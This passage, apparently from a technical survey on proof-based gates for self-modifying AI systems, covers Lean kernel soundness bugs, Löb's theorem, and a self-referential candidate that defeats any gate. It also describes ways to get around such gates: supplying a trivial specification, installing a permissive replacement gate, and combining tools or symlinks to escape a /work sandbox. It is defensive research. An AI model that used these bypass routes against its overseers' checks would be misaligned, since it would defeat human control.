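| The proof contains "sorry" or an added axiom | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The proof relies on compiled code through `native_decide` | The same axiom audit |
| The submission proves an easier theorem | Require a statement identical to the trusted one |
| The submission changes a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial | Require identical versions of everything the statement depends on |
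| A command adds a theorem without kernel checking | Replay the whole submission through the kernel |

Adamczewski and Bloom list the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment as the parts that must still be trusted. Comparator cannot check whether the reference statement expresses the intended problem, so Bloom reviewed each statement their automated pipeline produced.

A gate for self-modification needs the same separation. If the proposer supplies the specification along with the candidate and proof, it can choose a specification that the candidate trivially satisfies. The developer has to supply the specification and the permitted axioms.

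### When the kernel accepts a falsehood

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a false theorem. Developers repaired several in Lean between July and September 2026, and AI systems helped find most of them.

According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

The second bug did affect Comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ with $3n + 1$. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers released a fix one hour after the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem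 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The error involved data types defined partly in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For some of these types, the kernel skipped part of its type checking. Openwall (2026) published a demonstration that used the bug to prove "0 = 1" without added axioms, so an axiom audit would not have detected it. Replaying the proof would not have detected it either, because the replay uses the same kernel.

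A second kernel may help, since nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, did not have this bug. But a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated (Lean, 2026). Nanoda's bug had been fixed only shortly before, so the developers advised users who check untrusted proofs to update both programs.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction that he had found using the company's internal models. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. This test never accepts a false equality, but it can miss a true one. According to Lean's description of the bug, the kernel could reject a direct comparison of $v_0$ and $v_2$ but accept it after comparing $v_0$ with $v_1$ and $v_1$ with $v_2$, because it combined the stored results. A specially written input exploited this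 inconsistency to prove a contradiction. The repaired kernel stores each comparison separately, so the order of comparisons no longer matters.

Nanoda caught both known exploits of that bug, but it accepted a false proof based on the second bug, which concerned how the kernel recognizes logical statements. Checking a proof with two kernels is safer than using one, but both can contain the same mistake. The third bug was in Lean's memory management, and triggering it required at least 18 GB of free memory. The developers fixed all three bugs and added further checks to the kernel.

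All three bugs require deliberately constructed input, as Lean (2026) points out, so they matter mainly when proofs come from an untrusted source, such as a language model submitting them to a gate. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." Developers of such gates should require agreement from two kernels and keep the proofs of admitted candidates. After each kernel repair, they can replay those proofs to check whether the running system contains a change that the gate should have rejected.

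### Learned systems and harm in the physical world

The specifications above describe programs and data. Researchers disagree about whether proofs can also limit the harm that a learned system causes in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) think proofs can. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose combining a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves how likely the system is to stay within that specification, according to the world model.

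Their argument has several premises. Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems. A world model need not be exact, because it can cover many possibilities and be conservative. It only needs enough detail for the task. AI systems can help write the models and proofs, since a small checker can verify a proof no matter who produced it.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such guarantees are out of reach for the threats people care about most. Proofs apply to symbols and models, not directly to the world. Many serious harms involve biology and human behavior, and nobody can model these precisely enough or measure their starting conditions in enough detail. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

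Both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its model. A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most $\varepsilon$, and that for any event the model's probability differs from the real one by at most $\eta$. Then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \eta.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $\eta$ at 1%, the theorem guarantees a bound of only about 1%. A better proof can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\eta$. The $\eta$ term is unnecessary if the model is conservative enough to cover everything that can happen in the real system, but a proof within the model cannot establish that the model does so.

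Estimating $\eta$ from the number of harms observed in use would make the proof unnecessary, because the same observations would bound the total risk directly. The proof adds something only if the developer has separate evidence for the model's assumptions. Engineers can test the strength of a material thousands of times without waiting for bridges to collapse. Developers can test some parts of a world model in a similar way, but it is hard to see how they could test a society's response to a new technology.

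Newer work gives some support to each side. Kang and Kim argue that mathematics alone cannot settle whether a learned probability is true, because the answer depends on the world. They also reject as circular proofs that simply assume future data will be independent draws from the same source as past data. This supports Dickson's first premise. SEVerA's guarded calls, however, show that a proof can cover a program with learned parts when the property being proved is about outputs that a checker can examine.

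Longer tasks are more difficult. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks performed by language-model agents. In one study they reviewed, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is only one study, but it illustrates how a rule for individual actions can fail to prevent the harm it was meant to stop.

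Whether a developer can get a useful guarantee therefore depends largely on the property to be proved. Suppose an AI system can order synthetic DNA. A developer could realistically prove that it never orders a sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, if every order goes through the verified program. Proving that it never orders anything harmful would require a model of how any possible sequence affects living things, and no current model comes close. The list gives a weaker guarantee, and biologists would have to judge how much danger it leaves out.

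## When the gate itself can be modified

The induction over admissions used the same gate at every step. If a candidate may replace the gate, later candidates are checked by a different one, and the proof about the old gate no longer covers them.

Suppose the 100 MB program has a 200 MB limit, and its gate requires a proof that each candidate's peak memory use stays within that limit. A candidate keeps memory use at 100 MB but installs a new gate that admits everything. The candidate's proof is correct, so the old gate admits it. The next candidate uses 500 MB, and the new gate admits it.

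The invariant therefore has to cover the gate as well as the program. It becomes "peak memory use is at most 200 MB, and the gate admits only candidates for which this whole condition holds". To preserve it, the old gate must require a proof that any new gate is sound. If the new gate also works by checking proofs, that proof must show that a candidate is safe whenever the new gate accepts a proof of its safety. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory cannot prove this in general about its own proofs.

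### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Arithmetic can describe proofs by coding them as numbers, so $T$ can express the statement "$T$ proves $A$", written $\mathrm{Prov}(A)$. Löb's theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \mathrm{Prov}(A) \rightarrow A, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

The theory $T$ can prove "if $A$ has a proof in $T$, then $A$ is true" only for statements $A$ that it can already prove.

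The proof uses a self-referential sentence $L$, constructed by Gödel's method, that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $A$". Suppose that $T$ proves $\mathrm{Prov}(A) \rightarrow A$.

1. If $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ also proves $\mathrm{Prov}(L)$, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. From $L$ and $\mathrm{Prov}(L)$ together, $T$ proves $A$.
2. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves $\mathrm{Prov}(L) \rightarrow \mathrm{Prov}(A)$.
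3. Combining this with the supposition, $T$ proves $\mathrm{Prov}(L) \rightarrow A$.
4. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$.
5. $T$ therefore proves $\mathrm{Prov}(L)$, and by step 3 it proves $A$.

If $T$ could prove $\mathrm{Prov}(A) \rightarrow A$ for every $A$, it would prove every statement, including $0 = 1$, and would be inconsistent.

Suppose the current gate admits a candidate $c$ when it receives a proof in $T$ of $\mathrm{Safe}(c)$, and a proposed new gate applies the same rule with faster code. To show that the new gate is sound, $T$ must prove $\mathrm{Prov}(\mathrm{Safe}(c)) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(c)$ for every $c$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for candidates it can already prove safe.

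$T$ cannot prove that the new gate will always reject a candidate already known to be unsafe. Let $c_0$ be a version that always uses 500 MB, so $T$ proves that $c_0$ is unsafe. Suppose $T$ could also prove that the new gate will never accept a proof of $\mathrm{Safe}(c_0)$. It would then have proved that at least one statement has no proof in $T$. Only a consistent theory leaves any statement unproved, so $T$ would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

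A stronger theory in the new gate doesn't help. If $T$ can show that the new theory includes all of $T$'s theorems, then trusting the new theory would also mean trusting $T$, and the same argument applies.

None of this makes the system unsafe, because a gate that requires a soundness proof in $T$ will reject every replacement as strong as itself, even an exact copy.

### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this obstacle in 2013 under the name "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it can approve a successor that works by the same standards, so that the pattern can repeat. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) examines their setting, in which an agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Activating a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will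 achieve the goal. It can prove that the successor will have a proof for each action, but it cannot conclude from this that the proven statements are true.

One partial solution is to let each successor use a weaker theory. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) calls this descending trust. A theory $T_{100}$ can prove that the theorems of $T_{99}$ are true, $T_{99}$ can do the same for $T_{98}$, and so on. Each replacement uses up one level, so the designer has to decide at the start how many replacements the system will need.

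Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but nonstandard, and thinks their nonstandard character is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

Another difficulty with endless sequences is that an agent may prove it will reach its goal and yet never reach it. A comment on the forum post *Tiling Agents* raises the question of when such a proof can be trusted, and cites the procrastination paradox as a case where it can't. Suppose some agent in the sequence has to press a button, and any agent may leave the job to its successor. If each agent can prove that a later one will press the button, each can justify waiting, and none ever presses it.

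Claims that something never happens are less vulnerable to this. If "memory use never exceeds 200 MB" were false, some finite run would exceed the limit, and the steps of that run would give a proof in $T$ that the claim is false. So if $T$ is consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true. For safety properties of this kind, a gate based on $T$ needs only the consistency of $T$, but $T$ cannot prove its own consistency.

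Probabilistic reasoning may avoid Löb's obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent can approve a successor because the expected outcome is good, even if a bad outcome remains possible.

### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver starts with a smaller problem, in which a machine may act once it has established a statement $A$. The machine has an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved $A$, the machine has established $\mathrm{Prov}(A)$ but not $A$, so it must check the proof line by line, even though the result of the check is certain in advance.

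A developer could let $\mathrm{Prov}(A)$ permit any action that $A$ permits. That solves this case but not others. For example, the machine might prove "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable" without proving either half. Either half should be enough to permit the action, but neither rule applies to the combined statement.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, $\Box A$, read as "$A$ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for $A$. One of its axioms is $A \rightarrow \Box A$. The system deliberately omits the reverse, $\Box A \rightarrow A$, and does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The extended theory can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is too. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the theory cannot remove the $\Box$ and conclude that it is consistent.

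The developer then adds the "box rule", which lets the machine take any action given $\Box A$ that it could take given $A$. The machine can derive $\Box A$ from "$A$ is true or $A$ is provable", and then act. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible. The box rule is therefore as trustworthy as the original theory. The developer still has to accept that theory's soundness on other grounds, so the rule moves the assumption from the machine's reasoning into its design.

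Replacing a gate is harder than replacing an assistant because the old gate must approve in advance every decision the new one might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the second agent prove theorems but take no actions. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

He also describes an endless sequence of acting agents, using constants $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \dots$ with $\kappa_i = \kappa_{i+1} + 1$. Agent $i$ needs a proof with $\kappa_i$ boxes in front of the goal. Each agent's requirement looks stricter than its predecessor's, which lets the predecessor approve it. The construction is consistent because a proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and large enough whole numbers satisfy any finite set of them. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the equations, because they would have to decrease forever, and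 it is hard to say what an agent that follows the construction has been guaranteed.

### A candidate that depends on the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. It applies to any automatic gate, whether or not the gate uses proofs. In their model, agents are programs, and a program's true score is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise its score is 0. The gate receives the current program $p$ and a candidate $q$, always stops, and answers "accept" or "reject". It is reliable if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than $p$, and non-conservative if it accepts every such candidate.

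Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0. The candidate $q$ works as follows:

1. It obtains its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can do.
2. It runs the gate on $p$ and $q$.
3. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts $q$, and 1 if the gate rejects it.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0, so the gate is unreliable. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. Therefore, no gate that always stops can be both reliable and non-conservative for every pair of programs.

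A safety gate has the same problem with a program that runs the gate on itself, deletes a protected file if the gate admits it, and otherwise does nothing. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result for gates is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate on which a given gate fails, and they also formalized their main theorems in Lean.

The result extends to a task that looks easier. A searcher reads a list of proposals, and may also read the code that generates the list. It only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. The proof builds a list whose first entry outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise, while every other entry is a copy of $p$. If the searcher chooses the first entry, that entry is not an improvement. If it chooses any other entry, or none, it misses the only improvement.

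Randomness does not remove the limit either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on every pair. On each pair, it can use only finitely many coin sequences before it stops. A deterministic program could run the gate on all of them, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be reliable and non-conservative, which the first theorem rules out.

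Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to write the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict the gate. The impossibility theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because that gate is not a fixed program, but the person can still decide wrongly.

### Time limits and finite lists

The impossibility result does not apply if the score depends only on what a program does within $T$ steps and the proposer submits a finite list of candidates. The gate can then run each one for $T$ steps and compare the scores. The self-referring candidate runs out of time and scores 0 because it has to run the gate before it can answer, and the gate takes more than $T$ steps.

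The guarantee now concerns the time-limited score, which can move in the opposite direction from the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows this. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Update | Correct within $T$ steps (the gate's score) | Correct but slower | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
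| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another wrong. The gate accepts all five updates, correctly by its own standard, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. No candidate refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

For safety, the equivalent fault is a program that waits until step $T+1$ to delete the file. If the deployed system also stops every program after $T$ steps, the program can never do this. A test limited to $T$ steps therefore gives a full guarantee only if the deployed system enforces the same limit.

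### Gates that may reject safe candidates

A gate can stay reliable by giving up non-conservatism. One way is to require a valid proof for each candidate, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a bad candidate. It always stops, because checking a proof takes finite time.

According to Moser and colleagues, such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. With their score, the difficulty is in proving how the old program scores. A recorded run can show that a candidate outputs 1, but the old program may score 0 because it never stops, and no finite run can show that. With safety, the difficulty is in proving what the candidate does, since "never deletes the file" is a claim about all its possible runs. Any fixed proof system will lack proofs for some safe candidates.

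The theorem does not establish how many useful candidates a proof-based gate rejects. The candidate it forces a sound gate to reject is a program designed to misbehave if admitted, and a developer loses nothing by rejecting it. A proposer can also look for changes that are easy to prove, as SEVerA's planner did after its first formula failed verification.

Moser and colleagues' theorem means that a sound but incomplete gate will reject some good candidates. Löb's theorem means that the gate also cannot use its own theory to approve an equally strong replacement for itself.

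### Restricting what candidates can be

Another option is to restrict the candidates to programs that cannot run the gate. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) studies programs that combine eight true-or-false inputs in a fixed tree of seven nodes. Each node applies AND, OR or XOR (which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true). The eight inputs have only 256 possible combinations, so a checker can compare a program with its specification on all of them. This checker always stops, accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one.

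Lu also limits which nodes a proposer may change. The original program uses AND at every node. The proposer can produce 81 different functions if only the four lowest nodes may change, and 2,187 if all seven may.

Under the narrower permission, no proposer, however capable, can make the program compute "all of the first four inputs are 1, or all of the last four are". AND, OR and XOR all output 0 when both inputs are 0, so each half of the tree outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. While the top node remains AND, the whole program therefore outputs 0 whenever either half's inputs are all 0. But that function outputs 1 when one half's inputs are all 1 and the other half's are all 0.

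Better search helped within the permitted set. With all seven nodes open, a method that learned from failed attempts needed an average of 10.42 calls to the checker, compared with 1,094 for blind enumeration. Both could reach the same 2,187 functions. The example involves no learned system. Exhaustive checking will not work for ordinary software because the checking time doubles with each extra input, but a fixed limit on what candidates may change does carry over to larger systems.

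### A kernel that no candidate can change

The simplest way to apply such a limit is to put the gate outside the modifiable part. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, describe an operating system that may replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Its update mechanism makes two checks:

1. A proof must show that the new version is safe until someone invokes its own update mechanism.
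2. A comparison of the code must show that the new version's update mechanism, including the proof checker, is identical to the current one or has been removed.

The comparison makes "the gate is the original gate" part of the invariant. The first check covers the new version's behavior up to the next update, when the same gate applies again, so the induction works as before. The developer establishes the gate's soundness once, before the system starts, so the system never has to prove it. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the developer can use a stronger theory or assume that a well-studied logic is sound.

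Everything outside the gate can change, including the proposer. In Kumar and Fallenstein's design, an untrusted "suggester" produces an action and a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. A small verifier checks the proof and uses the default if the check fails.

This arrangement fixes the specification, the logic, the proof checker and the update mechanism. It assumes that the logic is sound, that the checker implements it correctly, and that only the update mechanism can change the protected code. Its main disadvantage is that the system cannot change its own checker. A system with a fixed copy of Lean's kernel could not have installed the repairs of July to September 2026. Someone outside the system would have had to install them and re-establish the guarantee for the repaired kernel. Amin's tower allows a level's gate to change through the level above, but it also relies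 on a proof kernel outside the tower.

### Milawa

Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, about 800 of which define the original checker. That checker accepts only proofs written out in full, which become extremely long. The command `switch` installs a new checker that can accept shorter proofs.

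Before the switch, the user must prove a "fidelity claim" about the new checker, and the current checker must accept the proof. The claim is roughly that

$$\text{if the new checker accepts a proof of } A,\ \text{the original checker would accept some proof of } A.$$

This avoids Löb's obstacle because the user proves only that a longer proof of $A$ exists, not that $A$ is true. If the new checker accepts a whole rewriting step as one line, the user shows how to expand that line into small steps that the original checker accepts.

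When Milawa starts, it installs a series of checkers this way, from level 2, which adds rules for propositional logic, to level 11, which adds high-level proof methods. An induction covers the whole series:

1. The original checker accepts only theorems of Milawa's logic.
2. Suppose the same is true of the current checker, and it accepts the fidelity claim for a new one. The fidelity claim is then a theorem of Milawa's logic.
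3. The logic is sound, so the fidelity claim is true.
4. The new checker therefore also accepts only theorems of Milawa's logic.

Step 3 moves from "provable" to "true", which Milawa's logic cannot justify on its own. Davis and Myreen justified it in HOL4, a separate proof assistant, by proving that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's source code implements it faithfully. They also connected these results to Jitawa, a Lisp system with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. The combined theorem guarantees that Milawa running on Jitawa proves only true statements, however the user applies `switch`.

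Because the fidelity claim always refers to the original checker, small departures cannot accumulate as they did under the 10% memory rule. But the same condition prevents any increase in logical strength. A new checker can allow shorter proofs or reject proofs that the old one accepted, but it cannot make a formula provable that had no proof before.

The logic, the kernel's command loop and the standard of comparison therefore remain fixed. The theorem assumes that HOL4 is sound, that its model of the processor's instructions is accurate, that the processor works as specified, and that an unverified 200-line C program correctly allocates memory and starts Jitawa. Milawa's user interface is outside the guarantee. It deliberately lets users skip proofs while they work, because the verified kernel checks the finished proofs.

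### A stronger outer theory

Fallenstein and Kumar's second approach allows the update mechanism itself to change. They work in higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of the HOL4 proof assistant, and represent a copy of HOL inside itself. They want to show that any statement the inner copy proves is true in the outer logic.

Fallenstein and Kumar start from an earlier soundness theorem, which shows that anything provable in the inner logic is true in every model, that is, in every mathematical structure that satisfies the logic's axioms. They then build one model in which the inner statement means the same as the outer one. Their software proves this match for each statement, working up from the statement's smallest parts.

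Because of Löb's theorem, the outer logic needs an extra assumption, here that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller sets by taking all their subsets or by combining fewer than that many of them. A set that large can contain a complete model of HOL. The inner logic cannot use the same assumption, so this method alone approves only one generation of successors.

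To continue, Fallenstein and Kumar use a series of assumptions. Let $\mathrm{LCA}(t)$ mean roughly that there are $t$ such cardinals, each larger than the last, and let $\mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$ mean that version $v$ and the versions it permits behave safely for $t$ updates. The update mechanism admits $v$ only with a proof in the inner logic that

$$\text{for every } t:\quad \mathrm{LCA}(t) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t, v).$$

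Their theorem then shows in the outer logic that

$$\text{for every } t:\quad \mathrm{LCA}(t+1) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t, v).$$

The outer logic needs one more cardinal than the inner proof. But if a version behaves safely before its first update, and every $v$ it admits is safe for $t$ updates, then that version is safe for $t+1$ updates. So the result for the admitting version $v_0$ is $\mathrm{LCA}(t+1) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t+1, v_0)$. This has the same form as the condition on candidates, so the next version can keep the same general mechanism or propose another and prove it safe.

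For a guarantee covering three updates, the developer assumes three nested cardinals. After one update, two remain, and two cardinals are enough to cover them. Descending trust has a similar countdown, but the designer has to choose the starting number in advance. Here the proof covers every $t$ at once, so no particular update has to be the last.

To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, the developer must assume $\mathrm{LCA}(t)$ for every $t$. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a still larger cardinal, a Mahlo cardinal, would provide a model in which all these assumptions hold. Set theorists often study such cardinals, but the usual axioms of set theory do not prove that they exist. The definition of safety must also stay the same across updates, because each update's proof refers to the same predicate.

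This approach could allow changes that Milawa forbids. A new Milawa checker may accept only formulas that were already provable, but Fallenstein and Kumar suggest requiring only that the formulas a new checker accepts be true. They leave that system to future work. They implemented the reflection theorem in HOL4, but not a complete self-modifying agent based on it.

Kumar and Fallenstein later began building such an agent for Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect and reprogram one another. By 2017 they had formalized Botworld and partly proved the suggester and verifier correct. One obstacle was that each proof had to include definitions of the whole simulated world, and their reflection software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that finishing the agent would take about four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on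 the tools it required.

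## Turning a test record into a system theorem, step by step

Suppose an agent rewrites its own file-handling tools and must never write outside the `/work` directory. In testing, its gate admitted none of 300 unsafe candidates. If later candidates resemble the tested ones, this result supports a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the gate's false-admit rate. A guarantee for the whole system requires seven more steps.

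### Defining a write outside the directory

The obvious property, that every path a tool writes to begins with `/work/`, does not confine writes to that directory. The path `/work/../etc/hosts` leads to `/etc/hosts`, because `..` means the parent directory. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another location, so if `/work/logs` redirects to `/etc`, a write to `/work/logs/hosts` changes `/etc/hosts`. A hard link gives one file two names, so `/work/a` and `/etc/hosts` can be the same file.

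The property therefore has to refer to the file that changes, not to the text of the path:

$$\mathrm{Safe}(s):\quad \text{for every write on the way to } s,\ \text{all real names of the changed file lie in } \texttt{/work}.$$

A real name is a location in the directory tree after following any symbolic links. Creating, deleting and renaming a file all count as writes.

Writing this definition down can change the test record. Suppose the original labeler looked only at path text and marked two admitted candidates as safe, although they write through symbolic links. Under the new definition they are false admits, so the record becomes 2 of 302 and the upper bound rises to about 2.1%.

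A person has to review the definition, because no program can compare it with what the developer wants. Example runs help the reviewer check that a write to `/work/notes.txt` satisfies the property and that the three tricks above violate it.

### Checking one tool

The developer could demand a separate proof for every candidate or limit what candidates can express. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime, written in Lean, that takes the second approach. An agent writes a new tool as a "sealed program", whose type lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. The program can act only through functions that the runtime supplies, and those functions require tokens that match the agent's permissions. Since the program cannot create tokens, a new tool can do no more than the agent that wrote it could already do.

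In the example, the gate admits only tools that change files solely through the function `safeWrite`. It reads a path, relative to `/work`, one component at a time and tracks the depth, adding one for a name and subtracting one for `..`. It refuses the path if the depth ever falls below zero. `reports/../notes` passes because its depths are 1, 0 and 1, while `reports/../../etc` fails because its depth reaches −1 at the third component. By induction on the number of components, an accepted path never climbs above `/work`.

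That proof assumes there are no symbolic links. If `/work/logs` is a symbolic link to `/etc/ssl`, the path `logs/../hosts` has depths 1, 0 and 1, but the operating system follows the link to `/etc/ssl`, goes up to `/etc` and opens `/etc/hosts`. `safeWrite` must also refuse to follow symbolic links or to change a file that has another name outside `/work`. In L3M, a Lean theorem likewise covers the text of the path, and a run-time check refuses the links.

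### Covering every sequence of tools

Suppose instead that the developer leaves the link check out of `safeWrite` and has the gate look for links in `/work` when it admits a tool. One tool creates symbolic links inside `/work`, and another writes to `logs/hosts`. The gate finds no links and admits both. Each tool is harmless alone, but once the first has pointed `logs` at `/etc`, the second tool's write to `logs/hosts` changes `/etc/hosts`.

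With the link check inside `safeWrite`, we only need the invariant that every installed tool can change files only through `safeWrite`. The usual induction over admissions then covers any sequence of tools.

### Closing the ways around the gate

The agent may write anything inside `/work`. If the system keeps its installed tools in `/work/tools`, the agent can overwrite an admitted tool with unchecked code without writing outside `/work`. The overwritten tool can then write anywhere. To prevent this, the system has to check a tool every time it loads one and run the same bytes it checked. If it read the file once to check it and again to run it, another tool could change the file in between.

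The developer therefore needs to list every way the system can load code or change a file, and prove that each goes through the gate or `safeWrite`. The list should include shell access, since one unrestricted shell command can write anywhere. L3M's build searches the code for operating-system calls outside a short list of approved modules and fails if it finds one. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that this search is not a proof.

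### Reaching the running program

The proofs so far may concern only a model. L3M's theorems are about Lean functions that the runtime itself executes, so the compiler and the surrounding code still have to be trusted. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) goes further with a small JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code while it runs. This is close to self-modification because much of the code the engine executes does not exist when the proof is finished.

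Ebner's proof deals with this in two parts. The first shows that a Lean model of the code generator produces only safe code, whatever program it receives. The second shows that the generator in the real executable writes exactly the same code as the model. The final theorem covers every reachable state of the executable, instruction by instruction, so users don't have to trust the C compiler.

The theorem rules out crashes, including attempts to use memory that is unmapped or protected. It does not rule out a well-formed request to write to the wrong file, so the `/work` example needs its own theorem, although a proof could follow the same plan.

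### Listing the assumptions

Some facts, such as how Linux resolves a path, stay outside every proof. L3M turns several of them into "named assumptions", which are formal statements that appear as explicit conditions in a theorem, and gives observations that would show them to be false. In the example, one such assumption is that no other process creates a link in `/work` between the check in `safeWrite` and the write itself. Such a link could redirect a write that had already passed the check.

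An axiom audit confirms that the proof adds nothing to this list. The developer can also replay the proof through other kernels. Lean (2026) lists three besides its own reference kernel.

### Changing the gate

If the gate and the specification are outside `/work`, the property protects them too. The first write outside the directory would have to come from a tool that the original gate had admitted, and the theorem rules out such a write. Someone outside the system then has to make any change to the gate, as with other fixed kernels.

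That person should control the specification as well. In L3M, a change that breaks a theorem will not build, but Eisenach and colleagues point out that a change that edits the theorem will build. They therefore want someone other than the agent improving the runtime to control the specification and evaluation criteria.

The claims in the following table accumulate, so each relies on the rows above it.

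| Stage | Artifact | Who or what checks it | Strongest justified claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test record | 300 labeled unsafe candidates and the gate's verdicts | The labeler | With 95% confidence, the gate admits fewer than 1% of unsafe candidates like these. |
| Formal property | A definition of $\mathrm{Safe}$ | A person, with example runs | "Writes outside `/work`" now has an exact meaning. There is no new claim about safety. |
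| Sound check | The gate's rules and a soundness theorem | The proof kernel | In the model, any admitted tool writes only inside `/work` when it runs alone. |
| Invariant | An inductive proof | The proof kernel | In the model, no sequence of admitted tools writes outside `/work`, if every change goes through the gate. |
| No bypass | A list of all ways to load code or change files, with a proof for each | The kernel for the proofs, people and build tools for the list | In the model, nothing the agent does writes outside `/work`. |
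| Refinement | A proof that the program refines the model | The proof kernel | The running program never writes outside `/work`, if its surroundings behave as modeled and the axioms are true. |
| Audit | A list of axioms, named assumptions and trusted components | An axiom audit, other kernels and operating-system experts | The running program never writes outside `/work`, if the assumptions on this list hold. |
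| Rule for gate changes | A statement of who may replace the gate and what they must prove | People outside the system | The guarantee survives every change the agent can make, and every new gate that meets the rule. |

### When a stage stalls

Suppose the developer cannot finish the refinement proof for the part of `safeWrite` that asks the operating system to open a file. The rest of the theorem still holds with one added assumption, which the developer can test directly. If the model distinguishes four kinds of path component (an ordinary name, `.`, `..` and a symbolic link), there are 5,460 possible patterns with up to six components, and a program can try them all on the real system. The claim becomes "the program never writes outside `/work` if Linux resolves paths as modeled, which it did for every pattern of up to six components". This claim still depends partly on testing, but the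 remaining uncertainty is about one small function instead of everything a proposer might invent.

A stalled proof can also yield a narrower theorem. If the agent cannot do its job without an unrestricted shell, the developer can still prove that its *file tools* never write outside `/work`. L3M has several limits of this kind. For example, its budget theorem covers one batch of loans from an agent to the agents it starts, not all the loans and repayments in a long run.

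Sometimes the intended theorem is false. The simplest form of one L3M claim is that every agent's permissions lie within those recorded for the agent at the top of its family tree. This fails even for the top agent's immediate children, because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's record does not list. Eisenach and colleagues proved the counterexample in Lean, then proved a weaker bound that allows for the extra access.

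Developers should decide in advance when to fall back on a weaker claim. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to build fully verified software repositories, unfinished runs cost more than finished ones.

### What tests are for after the proof

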